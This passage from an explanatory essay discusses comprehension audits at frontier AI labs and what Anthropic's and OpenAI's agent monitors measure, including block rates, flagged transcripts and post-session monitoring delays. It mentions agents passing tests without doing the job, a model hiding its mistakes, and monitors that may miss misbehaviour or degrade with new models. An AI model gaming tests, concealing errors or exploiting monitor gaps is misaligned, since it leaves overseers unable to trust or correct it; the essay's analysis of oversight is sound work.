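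That is very little money for a frontier lab. The larger burdens are the time staff would have to spend studying AI's work so that they could explain it, and the delay that a failed audit could cause to a valuable model. If only one lab adopted binding audits, it would bear these burdens while its rivals did not. Bodkin and colleagues accept that competition could lead labs to weaken the audits, and think that rules binding on every lab would be the strongest protection.

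A few audits can reveal a widespread problem but not a rare one. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Even if all 22 contributions audited in the pilot passed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%.

Teams might also try to game the audits by cramming beforehand or reciting answers that an AI wrote. The short notice, the follow-up questions and the search for evidence from the time of the work make this harder. The rule that a failed audit should not hurt anyone's performance review also helps, because it gives people less reason to bluff. A lab could still assign one person on each project to learn everything while the rest approve whatever agents produce, and the team might pass as long as that person really contributed to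 the project. That would be better than nobody understanding the work, but the people making the decisions might still not understand what they are deciding.

Auditors may hesitate to fail an important project just before a release if the lab pays them or can end their access. Bodkin and colleagues suggest mandatory audits in which the lab doesn't choose its auditor.

It is harder to say how much understanding is enough. Programmers rarely read the machine code that compilers produce from their programs, and few people think they have lost control as a result. Chan and colleagues similarly note that higher-level programming languages let people build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intended. Perhaps researchers could direct agents in the same way, without reading the code they write.

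The comparison works only if agents become about as dependable as compilers. Compiler bugs are rare, and a compiler follows fixed rules that its makers can test. An agent may misunderstand what someone wants, or pass a test without doing the job. Until labs can show that AI review reliably catches such failures, it is reasonable to require that a person understand the important parts of the work. The required depth of understanding could fall as that evidence improves.

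Nuclear operators have to show that they understand their plant, but engineers know far more about how a reactor works than anyone knows about why a large model behaves as it does. The audits sensibly don't require knowledge that nobody has, so a team could explain every step of its training recipe, get full marks and still be unable to say why the resulting model hides its mistakes. A pass is evidence of how well people understand a model's development, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe.

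Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a frontier lab, and the grading rules are untested. In the pilot, pairs of auditors would grade separately, with a target of at least 90% agreement. Agreement alone wouldn't show that the test works, because two lenient auditors can agree perfectly. If the pilot found no gaps in understanding, the staff might understand their work well or the questions might be too easy. To find out, a few researchers from another team could study a project for a day and then take the audit in the real team's place. If they passed, the test would be too easy.

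### What Anthropic's monitors check

Anthropic's oversight figures instead measure how often automated systems block or flag agents' activity and how many cases reach people. In August 2026, an automated monitor checked every action by agents on the company's main internal platform before they could carry it out, Mint reports. It blocked more than 21,000 decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system examined agents' activity afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reached people each week, or one for every 2,000 flagged transcripts.

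The check before each action is a real safeguard, since a later alarm can't undo the damage. Help Net Security reported in June that Anthropic and OpenAI both monitored coding agents only after a session had ended. OpenAI's monitoring covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes, which is long enough for someone to merge a harmful change before the warning arrives.

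Neither full coverage nor a low blocking rate shows that the monitor catches what it should. It might block one decision in 47,000 because the agents behave well, or because it misses most of what they do wrong. Its accuracy may also drop when a new model arrives, since its rules reflect how the previous model behaved. Staging sabotage attempts and counting how many the monitor stops would give better evidence, but wouldn't test the people who rely on it.

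The monitoring figures cover the policing of agents, such as how much of their activity the company monitors and how often it flags their behaviour. They don't show who chooses the direction of research or which models to keep. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to rank 40 checkpoints, keep the best and delete the rest. The agent has permission to do all of this, so there is no reason for the monitor to block it, and the 50 cases that reach people that week may have nothing to do with the ranking. There would also be no reason to block the agent if the researcher had compared the checkpoints herself and told it which one to keep.
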